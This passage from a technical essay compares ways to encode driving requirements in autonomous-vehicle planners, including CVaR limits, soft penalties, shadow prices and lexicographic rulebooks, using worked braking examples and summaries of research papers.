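Majumdar and Pavone have doubts about subadditivity for low-level control. A humanoid robot may have to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, and it makes little sense to ask how risky each task would be alone. They also accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as collisions. If the loss is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, CVaR can't distinguish mild collisions from severe ones. It equals p / (1 − α) when the collision probability p is at most 1 − α, so limiting CVaR is equivalent to limiting p.

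CVaR can also reject a manoeuvre that it would accept whatever the car later learned about the road. Suppose the road ahead is equally likely to be wet or dry. If it is wet, the manoeuvre will brake at exactly 3 m/s². If it is dry, the manoeuvre will brake at 2 m/s², with a 0.7% chance of 9 m/s². At α = 0.95 the CVaR is 3.0 on the wet road and 2.98 on the dry one, so the manoeuvre meets a limit of 3 either way. Before the car knows which road it faces, the CVaR is 3.42 and the manoeuvre fails. A chance constraint on the same cost can't produce this inconsistency, because the overall probability of a breach is the average of the wet and dry probabilities. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the risk measure at each step to the risk calculated for the next, which restores consistency but makes the result harder to interpret.

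### Comparisons in simulation

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) compares several ways of handling risk in the same driving planner. In some simulated drives, a pedestrian ran or walked into the road, either alone or among other traffic. In others, another driver ran a red light. Each drive scored from 0 to 100, and it scored 0 if the car caused a collision, left the drivable area or made too little progress.

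| What the planner did | Pedestrian alone | Pedestrian in traffic | Red-light runner | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimized average cost | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| Minimized CVaR (worst half) | 84.1 | 79.2 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Minimized worst-case cost | 70.5 | 81.3 | 86.5 | 79.4 |
| Minimized average cost, collision risk at most 10% | 85.6 | 80.7 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| Minimized average cost, collision risk zero | 83.6 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 |

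CVaR had the best overall score of the five, but most of its lead came from the scenario with the red-light runner. The paper suggests that the collision limits had little effect there because the plans they ruled out already had a high average cost. CVaR came last in the scenario with a pedestrian in traffic. The planner minimized CVaR instead of keeping it below a threshold, so the results are better evidence about the measure than about any particular limit.

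Extreme caution can backfire, as it did in the scenario with a lone pedestrian. When the pedestrian walked slowly, the car needed to speed up slightly and pass first, and the worst-case planner scored 49 while the CVaR planner scored 100. The worst-case planner did better when the pedestrian ran, scoring 92 to the CVaR planner's 68. A sixth planner beat the other five with an overall score of 86.6. It minimized average cost but drew 80% of its predictions from a model that made other road users likely to collide with the car. In this test, giving dangerous behaviour more weight in the predictions worked better than changing the risk measure.

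He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, compared limits on average cost with limits on CVaR. They trained a small simulated robot to cross an arena with eight obstacles, and the cost was the number of time steps it spent within half a metre of an obstacle. Two methods that limited average cost led to collisions in 4% and 36% of runs. Three that limited CVaR led to collisions in 1.7%, 12% and 24%. The details of the training method evidently mattered at least as much as the type of limit. The gap between 1.7% and 4% is also small compared with the standard deviation of each figure, which is 4.9 points.

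Changing α within the same method gives a cleaner comparison. Collisions fell from 12% with α set to cover the worst 90% of runs to 10% for the worst half and 1.7% for the worst tenth. The robot also reached its goal more often as α covered fewer runs. This still isn't a pure test of CVaR, because training adjusted the weight on safety using the average cost plus an estimate of the VaR. On a physical robot, the version trained on the worst tenth collided in 8% of runs.

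### Choosing α and γ

A CVaR limit needs two numbers, the level α and the threshold γ. With γ set to 3 m/s², both manoeuvres pass at any α up to 0.93 and both fail at any α above 0.98. The limit accepts one and rejects the other only when α is between these values, and braking itself gives a designer no reason to choose a level in that range.

Chance constraints and CVaR limits both require two numbers, but γ is harder to interpret in a CVaR limit. In a chance constraint, γ is the limit for a single ride, whereas in a CVaR limit it applies to an average over many bad rides, which no passenger experiences. Someone's judgment that 3 m/s² is the hardest acceptable braking does not determine what the average should be over the worst 5% of rides.

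Designers can control the tail more closely by setting several CVaR limits, such as 3 m/s² at α = 0.95 and 5 m/s² at α = 0.99, but they must then justify four numbers. *DiffCVaR* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to adapt the level of risk, so the designer doesn't have to fix α in advance but still has to decide what the learning should reward.

### Estimating the tail

CVaR depends on the outcomes that are hardest to observe. Suppose an engineer records 100 rides with manoeuvre B and averages the worst five. There is a 37% chance that none of the rides includes a stop at 9 m/s², in which case the estimate is 2.0 and B looks gentle. One such stop gives the correct estimate of 3.4, and two give 4.8.

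Chance constraints have much the same problem. Stanford's *Chance Constrained Optimization* lecture slides call a 99.9% confidence level "meaningless" unless the tails are known. Nemirovski and Shapiro calculate that one standard method, which requires a plan to comply in every sampled future, needs 285,063 samples for a problem with 200 variables and a 1% tolerated probability of a breach. But a chance constraint only requires estimating how often breaches occur, while CVaR also requires estimating their size.

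CVaR offers some protection against wrong probabilities. It equals the highest average cost possible when the probability of any outcome can be multiplied by up to 1 / (1 − α). At α = 0.95 this factor is 20, so B's chance of a hard stop can rise from 1% to 20%. The average is then 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, the same as the CVaR. CVaR doesn't protect against outcomes that the model leaves out, because their probability is zero and stays zero when multiplied. As a further precaution, Li and colleagues train several networks on different samples of the data, treat disagreement about the CVaR as a sign of unreliability, and adjust the strictness of the car's safety constraints accordingly.

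### What the average assumes

CVaR averages outcomes, so it needs meaningful distances between them, whereas a chance constraint needs only their order. If comfort ratings are ordinal, relabelling them can change which plan has the worse tail. Suppose that, on a discomfort scale from 1 to 5, every ride in one plan's worst 5% rates 4, while another plan's worst 5% is split evenly between 3 and 5. Both tails average 4, but if the levels are relabelled 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the averages become 8 and 10, and only the first plan meets a limit of 9.

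Measuring braking in m/s² avoids that problem, but the designer must still judge how severe each stop is, which physics does not determine. If the designer scores stops by their excess over ordinary braking at 2 m/s², a stop at 9 m/s² scores 7 and a stop at 4 m/s² scores 2. At α = 0.95, a 1% chance of the harder stop then gives the same CVaR as a 3.5% chance of the milder one. If the designer squares the excess, the two stops score 49 and 4. A 1% chance of the harder stop then gives a CVaR of 9.8, while the milder stop can never give more than 4, however likely it is.

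A designer could reply that the gaps between comfort ratings need only be roughly known, as Larroulet Philippi suggests for many real scales. A plan that passes under every plausible spacing of the ratings is safe to accept, but plans near the limit will pass under some spacings and fail under others. Majumdar and Pavone avoid the problem by requiring all costs to be in money, where the gaps have a clear meaning, but someone then has to put a monetary cost on a hard stop.

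## Pricing violations instead of forbidding them: soft penalties

Soft penalties allow violations. The planner adds a penalty for any violations to a plan's other costs and picks the plan with the lowest total.

If discomfort grows gradually with braking, the penalty for it should too. In the earlier example with a limit of 2.0 m/s², the planner gave up three seconds to avoid an excess of 0.1 m/s², as if excess braking carried a penalty of at least 30 seconds per m/s². A designer setting the penalty directly might have chosen 10 seconds per m/s². The 58-second plan would then incur a 1-second penalty, for a total of 59 seconds, and beat the 61-second plan.

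A soft penalty also means that the planner always has a plan. The car that found a person lying in the road brakes at the necessary 4.5 m/s² and incurs a penalty for exceeding the limit by 2.5 m/s², provided that the penalty for hitting the person is larger. It needs no separate fallback rule. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013), a paper on very fast controllers, describes soft constraints as a common way to keep a disturbance from leaving the controller without a solution.

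### From a limit to a price

The weighted objective is:

minimise f(x) + w · max(0, g(x) − γ)

Here f, g and γ have the same meanings as before, and the weight w is the penalty per unit of violation. This version still has a threshold, because the penalty begins at γ. Many designers drop the threshold and minimise f(x) + w · g(x), which penalises all braking, however gentle.

Suppose x is a car's hardest braking in m/s². Comfort aside, the best value for the journey would be 5, and the cost of departing from it is (x − 5)². The comfort limit is 3:

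minimise (x − 5)² subject to x ≤ 3

The answer is x = 3, at a cost of 4. To find a price that gives the same answer, we write the Lagrangian, which replaces the limit with a charge of λ for each unit above 3 and a credit of λ for each unit below it:

L(x, λ) = (x − 5)² + λ(x − 3)

For a given λ, the penalized objective is lowest at x = 5 − λ/2, which equals 3 when λ is 4. This value of λ is the Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price, for a limit of 3. It is the rate at which the objective falls as the designer loosens the limit. Moving the limit from 3 to 3.1 lowers the objective from 4 to 3.61, a drop of 0.39, or nearly 4 per unit. The multiplier shrinks as the limit loosens, and reaches zero when the limit is 5 and no longer restricts the car.

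Once the designer sets the limit, a computer can find the shadow price by raising λ whenever the plan exceeds the limit and lowering it whenever the plan falls below it. If λ starts at zero and the computer adds the current excess at each step, λ rises to 2, 3 and 3.5, approaching 4, while braking falls from 5 to 4, 3.5 and 3.25, approaching 3.

### How heavy a penalty has to be

With a fixed penalty, the designer decides in advance how heavily to penalize violations. The table shows how hard the car brakes under several penalties on the excess over 3. In the last column, circumstances have changed, so the best braking for the journey is 8 instead of 5.

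| Rule | Braking when the target is 5 | Braking when the target is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit at 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Linear penalty, weight 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Linear penalty, weight 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Linear penalty, weight 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Quadratic penalty, weight 9 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Linear (weight 4) plus quadratic (weight 9) | 3 | 3.3 |

When the target is 5, a linear penalty with a weight of 4 or more holds the car exactly at the limit. This is an instance of the exact-penalty theorem. In a convex problem with a finite Lagrange multiplier λ\*, a linear penalty on the excess has the same solution as the hard limit if its weight is larger than λ\*. To see why, suppose each unit above the limit adds λ\* to the objective and each unit below it subtracts λ\*. No plan then has a lower total than the best plan within the limit. A heavier penalty on the excess, with no reduction for staying below the limit,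 can only raise the totals of other plans.

A quadratic penalty never holds the car exactly at 3, because a very small excess adds almost no penalty. With a weight of 9 the car brakes at 3.2, and with a weight of 99 it still brakes at 3.02. The advantage is that the penalty per unit of excess grows with the excess, so with a weight of 9 the car brakes at only 3.5 when the target moves to 8. *Embedded Online Optimization* combines linear and quadratic penalties, and a large enough linear part makes the combined penalty exact.

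Engineers often use soft penalties as hard limits that can give way in an emergency. *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) recommends a penalty weight large enough that the controller breaks a limit only when no plan respects them all. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) softens the edges of the track because a real car may end up outside them, but prefers a smoother penalty to a purely linear one.

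The theorem's weakness is that λ\* depends on the situation. When the target moves from 5 to 8, the shadow price rises from 4 to 10. A weight of 4, which was just large enough before, now lets the car brake at 6, twice the limit, while the hard limit still works without adjustment.

### Where limits and prices stop being equivalent

In a convex problem, every limit has a matching penalty weight. Without convexity this can fail, as the three plans from the first example show. Suppose a planner has no braking threshold and minimises travel time plus w seconds for each m/s² of peak braking.

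| Plan | Time | Peak braking | Chosen when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentlest | 64 s | 1.2 m/s² | w is above 6.7 |
| Middle | 61 s | 1.9 m/s² | never |
| Fastest | 58 s | 2.1 m/s² | w is below 6.7 |

A limit of 2.0 selects the middle plan, but no fixed penalty per m/s² does. A penalty low enough to justify braking 0.7 m/s² harder to save the first three seconds also justifies braking another 0.2 m/s² harder to save three more. Driving produces many such gaps between plans, because a car can overtake a cyclist before a bend or wait until after it, with no option in between.

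*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the continuous example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. If the designer instead adds a multiple of sin x to the objective, no weight gives the constrained solution, sin x = ε. Any weight below 1 gives sin x = 1, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives sin x = 0, which is needlessly strict.

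Penalizing only the excess over the threshold solves the problem in both examples. In the first, any penalty weight above 30 seconds per m/s² of excess selects the middle plan. Ramirez and colleagues accordingly exempt such penalties from their criticism. But the shadow price no longer shows how large the weight must be. In the cosine example with a limit of 0.6, the shadow price is 0.75, yet the planner chooses the same plan as it would with no limit until the weight on the excess reaches 2.

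### A test on driving preferences

*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) appears to be the first direct comparison of hard constraints and soft penalties for driving preferences. It used a simple simulator with a three-lane highway and drives of 20 time steps. The car's goal was to keep to a target speed, and a weighted sum measured its bad driving. The weights included 0.8 for getting too close to other cars, 0.5 for driving backwards, 0.3 for leaving the street, 0.3 for speeding and 0.05 for straying from the lane.

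One version of the car had to keep this score at or below 1. The other subtracted a multiple of the score from its reward. They then changed the scenario in two ways:

- The goal changed from keeping a target speed to pulling over to the right. The penalty from the original scenario was now too strong, and the car did not pull over. The car with the limit did.
- The goal stayed the same, but three vehicles blocked the road. The penalised car tried to drive between them to keep its speed. The car with the limit stopped.

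They also tried a range of weights in each of the three scenarios, and the best weight that kept the score below 1 was different in each. Even with the smallest weight they found that met the limit, the penalised car did worse at its goal than the car with the limit. The required weight also changed in the worked example, rising from 4 to 10 when the target moved. We would expect the penalised car's worse performance if the trade-off has gaps like the one between the three plans.

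The comparison's design favours limits in two ways. First, the penalty applied to the whole score instead of the excess over 1, so even a careful car was penalised for small lapses that the limit allowed. A heavy penalty on the excess alone would probably have come much closer to the limit's results. More importantly, the researchers chose both the weights and the threshold of 1 themselves and kept them the same in every scenario. They mainly studied an algorithm that learns an unknown limit from feedback, but they simulated that feedback instead of collecting it from people. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed limit transfers better than a fixed weight if the right limit stays the same, but it provides no evidence that people's limits do stay the same.

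The hard limit also allowed trade-offs between kinds of bad driving, because it applied to a single score that covered them all. Driving backwards counted ten times as much as straying from the lane, and a car could make up for more of one by doing less of the other. A designer who wants to prevent such trade-offs needs a separate limit for each rule.

A later theoretical result strengthens the case for limits. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove that even when two tasks have the same limits, there may be no single penalty, whatever its shape, that makes the right behaviour optimal in both. This is because their limits apply to averages. The best way to meet such a limit may be to choose at random, for example by taking a faster but riskier route on 30% of trips, whereas a planner that adds up rewards and penalties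 never needs to randomise.

### The trouble with choosing weights

In practice, designers have to weigh many requirements at once. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested how hard this is by training a character in a video-game arena to reach a goal. They wanted it to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the main reward's scale, in every combination.

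| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them and did well at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

A finer grid might have found better weights, but each additional requirement would multiply the number of runs. Roy and colleagues instead stated the desired frequencies as limits and adjusted the weights automatically during training. These limits are closely related to chance constraints, and a designer can set them without knowing the scale of the reward.

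With five requirements at once, the method produced a character that met them all but failed at its task, until the researchers added a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of attempts. When they tried an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, its penalty weight kept rising until training collapsed, and they had to limit how large the weights could become relative to one another. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that automatically adjusted weights can also oscillate without settling, and they use a fixed penalty on the excess instead.

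*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence of badly chosen penalties in driving. It examines published reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated car's driving while it learns. For nine of them, it was possible to compare a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination, and seven of the nine scored the crash higher.

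They then calculated the highest crash rate at which driving would still score better than staying parked under each formula. Suppose a formula gives 0 for staying parked, 1 for a completed trip and −9 for a crash. Driving then scores better as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. These scores set a limit on the crash rate, even though the designer never chose one. Under even the most cautious of the nine formulas, driving would score better than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

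These were research projects in simulation, and one of the nine was for a racing game. Keeping crash penalties low early in training can also help, because a learner that crashes often may otherwise learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a low penalty and raise it to its proper level as the car improves. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox's group had adjusted their formulas by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. That method can produce decent driving in the situations the team tested while leaving absurd penalties in place.

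Ramirez and colleagues also argue that hard limits make a company more accountable than penalties do. A company that loosens a limit from 2.0 to 2.5 m/s² has visibly changed its standard. Lowering a penalty weight from 12 to 9 may have the same effect but looks like routine tuning. They accept, however, that penalties may suit soft preferences and goals that compete on equal terms. Comfort is arguably a soft preference, but a legal limit on collision risk is not.

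### When the line ought to move

Defenders of penalties can fairly reply to the driving test that behaviour should sometimes change with the stakes, and a penalty allows this. The varying braking limits in the yellow-light study suggest that human drivers behave this way.

In the earlier example, the car's best braking moved from 5 to 8. If this happened because the passenger is late for a train, the designer may well want braking to stay at 3, and a penalty that lets it reach 6 has failed. But if a child has run into the road, the limit of 3 has failed. The equations are the same in both cases, so neither a fixed limit nor a fixed penalty can get both right unless something else in the model distinguishes them.

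One remedy is to rank avoiding the child above comfort, so that the comfort limit gives way only to safety. Another is to keep the penalty but penalize collisions much more heavily than delay. In the second approach, enough saved time can in principle still outweigh some extra collision risk. Whether that is a defect depends on whether one thinks safety should ever be traded for other goals, though driving at all means accepting some risk to get somewhere.

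### Loosening a limit at a stated cost

*Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) proposes a compromise for training machine-learning models. The designer sets a limit and a penalty for loosening it, and training determines how far to loosen it.

Let P(u) be the lowest achievable cost when the limit is loosened by u. Let h(u) be the designer's cost of loosening, which starts at zero and rises at least in proportion to u. The limit should loosen until the gain from a little more loosening equals its cost:

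−P′(u) = h′(u)

The left-hand side is the shadow price at the loosened limit. In the worked example, loosening the limit from 3 to 3 + u gives P(u) = (2 − u)², so the shadow price is 4 − 2u. If the designer sets h(u) = 9u², the marginal cost is 18u. The two are equal at u = 0.2, which gives a limit of 3.2 and a shadow price of 3.6. When the target moves to 8, the shadow price becomes 10 − 2u and the limit loosens to 3.5. If no solution meets the stated limit, the method loosens it enough that one does.

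These results match those for the quadratic penalty of weight 9 because penalizing the amount by which a limit must loosen to admit a plan is the same as penalizing the plan's excess. Hounie and colleagues show that if h is linear, the method reduces to an ordinary fixed penalty as long as the solution does not fall below the stated limit. The main practical difference is that the method outputs the limit it used, so an inspector can compare 3.2 with the 3 that the designer asked for.

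Later papers have used the same idea in other settings. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, search for a policy and its limits together when the limits aren't fixed before training. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies the idea to language models, with a separate limit for each training example. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) shows that capping the shadow prices has a similar effect. If the computer in the worked example stops raising λ at 3, braking settles at 3.5, as it does with a linear penalty of weight 3. With many limits, a cap tends to loosen only the few that are hardest to meet.

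Hounie and colleagues tested their method on image recognition. In one experiment, many participants trained a shared model on their own data, and the limit required the model to perform about as well for each of them as it did on average. The limit loosened most for participants whose data contained more of the rarer kinds of image, because it was hardest to meet for them. The researchers then ranked participants by accuracy and compared each rank with the same rank under the strict limit. In one of the four settings, accuracy rose at 92% of ranks, by at most 4.8 percentage points, but fell by 23.3 points at the worst-affected rank.

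None of these experiments involved driving, but the pattern matters for any limit meant to protect a minority. A comfort limit that loosened in this way across a fleet of cars could loosen most for people who are easily carsick, because driving gently enough for them adds the most travel time. The designer can prevent this by making h steeper, and in Hounie and colleagues' tests a steep enough h brought back almost the original limits. But someone still has to choose h, and so decide how much a passenger's nausea should count against other people's travel time.

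## Ranking requirements instead of weighing them: lexicographic orders and rulebooks

A planner that adds up penalties always trades safety against comfort at some rate. If it assigns 1 point to each m/s² of excess braking and 10,000 points to a collision, it will accept an added collision risk of up to 1 in 10,000 to brake 1 m/s² more gently. A heavier collision penalty changes the rate but doesn't remove it. Many people would say nobody should have to name such a rate.

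Ranking requirements takes less information than weighting them, because the designer can say that avoiding collisions matters more than comfort without saying how much more. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that weights can work well when every objective has a comparable unit, such as money. Usually, though, the objectives have very different units, such as money, time and carbon emissions.

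The simplest complete ranking is a lexicographic order, which compares plans the way a dictionary orders words. "Azure" comes before "bad" because a comes before b, and the later letters make no difference. To compare two plans, the planner lists each plan's violation scores from the most important requirement to the least. The better plan has the lower score at the first place where the lists differ.

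Suppose clearance ranks above comfort, and comfort above travel time. Plans A and B both leave enough clearance. Plan A exceeds the braking limit by 0.5 m/s² and takes 61 seconds, so its list is (0, 0.5, 61). Plan B stays within the braking limit and takes 75 seconds, so its list is (0, 0, 75). The plans tie on clearance and B is better on comfort, so the planner chooses B even though it takes 14 seconds longer. If B left a pedestrian 10 cm too little clearance, its list would start with 0.1 and the planner would choose A, however hard A braked.

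### Rulebooks

A complete ranking of driving requirements may be impossible to justify. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a more flexible system that they used for nuTonomy's self-driving cars.

In their system, a rule gives a violation score to everything that might happen on the road, including what other road users do. The designer chooses how to calculate the score. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, it could be the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down. No outcome counts as infeasible, because a car with only terrible options must still take the least terrible one.

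A rulebook is a set of rules with a preorder, which is a ranking where two rules may share a rank or have no ranking against each other. The ranking must be consistent, so if rule 1 ranks at least as high as rule 2, and rule 2 at least as high as rule 3, then rule 1 ranks at least as high as rule 3. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

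Censi and colleagues give the example of a car with an obstacle ahead and four possible paths:

| Path | Obstacle blocks it | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second |
| c | no | yes | no | third |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Their rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest and a short path lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie in between, and neither is ranked above the other. Paths b, c and d all beat a, and c beats d because it is shorter. But b stays in the lane and c keeps the clearance, so neither beats the other under the rulebook. If a developer then ranks lane keeping above clearance, b is best, and with the opposite ranking c is best.

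This is an example of refinement, and Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of refinement preserve every strict preference in the rulebook. A developer can rank two rules that were not ranked against each other, merge rules of equal rank into one score (for example, with a weighted sum), or add a new rule at the very bottom. Censi and colleagues imagine that regulators would set the main priorities after public debate, and that developers would settle the rest until the ranking was complete. A complete ranking gives a lexicographic order.

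The same approach could adapt an international rulebook to different countries. But a country that adds its own rule near the top may reverse preferences in the original, because only rules added at the bottom are sure to preserve them.

### Exact ties are rare

A lower-ranked rule affects the choice only when the options tie on every higher-ranked rule, and two measurements on a continuous scale almost never tie exactly. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of two plans with scores of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The first plan wins because its first score is 0.001 lower, even though its second score is fifty times as high.

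Violation scores avoid some of this, because all plans that comply with a rule score exactly zero, which is why A and B tied on clearance in the dictionary-style example. But the ties disappear once the planner takes uncertainty into account. Suppose the car that must leave a pedestrian 1 m of clearance has normally distributed prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. If it plans for 1.70 m, its average shortfall over all possible errors is about 1.0 mm. If it plans for 1.71 m, the average is about 0.9 mm. Each extra centimetre lowers the average but never brings it to zero, so under a strict ranking the car would move as far from the pedestrian as the higher-ranked rules allowed, however much comfort that sacrificed.

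### Thresholds return

The usual fix is to put thresholds back into the ranking. Tercan and Prabhu describe thresholded lexicographic ordering, which dates to a 1998 paper by Gábor and colleagues. The designer sets a threshold for every objective except the last, and a plan gets no credit for doing better than the threshold. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) writes this as min(τ, Q), where Q is the long-run value of an action for one objective and τ is the threshold. If the threshold for clearance is 1.5 m, then 1.6 m and 3 m both count as 1.5 m, and the plans are compared on the next objective.

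In 2015, Wray and colleagues instead proposed using slack, which limits how much worse an objective's result may be than the best possible one. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a journey. "I need to get there in 30 minutes" is a threshold, while a slack might allow the trip to take at most 20% longer than the fastest one possible. The fastest trip always meets the slack, even when traffic is too heavy for any trip to meet the threshold.

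However, slack has the drawback that losing a plan the car was not going to use can change its decision. Suppose plan A leaves 1.00 m of clearance, B leaves 1.08 m and C leaves 1.16 m, and that A is the most comfortable and C the least. The designer allows 10 cm of slack on clearance, so the car chooses the most comfortable plan within 10 cm of the best clearance available. With all three plans available, the best clearance is 1.16 m, so B and C qualify and the car chooses B. If C becomes unavailable, the best clearance is 1.08 m, so A and B qualify and the car chooses A.

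It would be worse to compare the plans in pairs and call any difference under 10 cm a tie. A would then beat B on comfort, B would beat C on comfort, and C would beat A on clearance, so no plan would be best. This is the sorites problem again, because differences too small to matter add up to one that does. A fixed threshold avoids both problems. If the threshold is 1.00 m, all three plans qualify and the car chooses A, whether or not C is an option.

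Wongpiromsarn combines thresholds with rulebooks and measures of risk. On each rule, the planner scores a plan by its excess risk over that rule's threshold γ:

max{risk − γ, 0}

Every plan at or below γ scores zero, so the planner can use lower-ranked rules to choose among them. Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting ranking is a preorder, which rules out cycles like the one among A, B and C. A chance constraint is a special case with two levels, the constraint on top and an objective such as travel time below. When no plan meets the constraint, a planner using the rulebook version picks the plan with the lowest excess, so the designer doesn't have to write a separate fallback rule.

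Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, tested this form on a simulated car merging between two others on a highway. The rules were, from the top:

| Rule | What the planner measured | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | Overlap with another car, averaged over the worst 5% of cases | 0.015 m |
| Spare the car behind | Its hardest braking, averaged over the worst 10% | 2.75 m/s² |
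| Keep a three-second gap | Shortfall from three seconds, averaged over the worst 10% | 2.0 s |
| Comfort | Acceleration, braking and curvature beyond comfortable levels | 0 |

The starting path met the collision and gap rules, but its risk for the car behind was 0.28 m/s² over the threshold. The planner soon found a path that was 0.07 m/s² under it. Some later candidates were even gentler on the car behind, but the planner didn't rank them higher for that. It improved comfort instead, and the best path's comfort score fell from 0.46 to 0.40 (lower is better). Without the thresholds, the planner would have had to keep reducing first the risk of a collision and then the braking of the car behind, and comfort would probably never have affected its choice of path.

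The thresholds can also differ considerably from their rules. The third rule requires a gap of three seconds, but its threshold allows an average gap of about one second in the worst tenth of cases. The ranking also did not eliminate all weights, because the comfort score is a weighted sum of two parts.

### Planning by minimum violation

Minimum-violation planning chooses the plan that breaks the rules least, in order of priority. Halder and colleagues describe a system that uses it as a last resort. An ordinary planner first looks for a trajectory that meets every requirement, and another program may try to repair a trajectory that fails. If neither succeeds, the minimum-violation planner deliberately proposes a trajectory that breaks some requirement. A safety operator or an automatic checker should approve it. If neither does, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids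 a collision.

The standard method works down the ranking one level at a time. It finds the lowest achievable violation of the top rule, then minimises violations of the second rule among the plans that achieve this, and so on. Each level adds a constraint to the next problem. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, rank their rules in three tiers (safety, law and comfort), with the car's ordinary driving objective below them. Their planner therefore has to solve four problems instead of one, ten times a second.

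Thresholds can reduce computation, because when some plan meets a level's threshold, the planner only has to filter out the plans that don't. Wongpiromsarn's planner found its final path within 22 milliseconds, not counting the time needed to evaluate risks. It requested about 370 risk evaluations, each of which could involve simulating 200 versions of the traffic. Wongpiromsarn says that in practice a neural network usually replaces these simulations.

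Rankings also make learning harder for software that learns by trial and error. Common learning methods estimate how good each action is in each situation, without regard to how the car got there. But if a threshold allows at most three hard stops per trip, the right action at a junction depends on how many the car has already made. Tercan and Prabhu show that the best-known thresholded learning method can fail even at a common kind of task, in which the first priority is to reach a goal and the second is to take a good route. They propose a method that improves the whole policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action.

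### Why fixed weights cannot reproduce a ranking

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no formula, whether a weighted sum or anything else, can give each plan a single number that reproduces a lexicographic order on a continuous scale. This rules out the simpler approach of letting an ordinary optimizer find the plan with the lowest number.

To see why, suppose that each plan has a clearance shortfall s, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and a discomfort score of either 0 or 1, and that some function U gives better plans lower numbers. For every s, the comfortable plan must come before the uncomfortable one, so U(s, 0) and U(s, 1) have a gap between them. If t is a larger shortfall than s, both plans with shortfall s must come before both plans with shortfall t, so the gaps for s and t cannot overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction, and because the gaps are separate,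 each value of s has a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so U cannot exist.

The argument fails if each score has only finitely many values. Halder and colleagues therefore sort violations into bins. In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Its collision score is 0 or 1, its score for lack of progress runs from 0 to 6, and its lane-keeping score from 0 to 3. Weights of 32, 4 and 1 then reproduce the ranking exactly, because the two lower-ranked scores, once weighted, add at most 6 × 4 + 3 = 27, which is less than 32. A path that overtakes and returns to its lane scores (0, 1, 1), or 5 in total. A path that stays in its lane and makes little progress scores (0, 5, 0), or 20, and one that collides scores (1, 4, 0), or 48.

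Bins also keep tiny differences from determining the ranking, because they turn near ties into exact ones. Two of the overtaking paths differ slightly in progress but fall into the same bin, so lane keeping determines their order, which is the reverse of what the exact scores would give. A tiny difference still matters when two scores fall on either side of a bin's edge. In tests on 10,000 random problems, smaller bins brought the results closer to the exact ranking. That is an improvement only if the designer wants the exact ranking, and Halder and colleagues introduced bins partly because that ranking is too sensitive to small differences.

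Without bins, large weights can approximate a ranking. For the plans with scores of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), the weight on the first score must be more than 98,000 times the weight on the second to preserve the ranking. If the first scores differed by only 0.0001, the ratio would have to exceed 980,000. No single finite ratio works for all pairs of plans, although one can be found for any given pair.

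*Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues) therefore changes the weights during the search. All the rules influence the plan at first, and the lower ones gradually lose weight relative to the higher ones. This is meant to avoid a problem with level-by-level planning, which can settle on a plan that looks good for the top rules but leaves no way to satisfy the lower ones.

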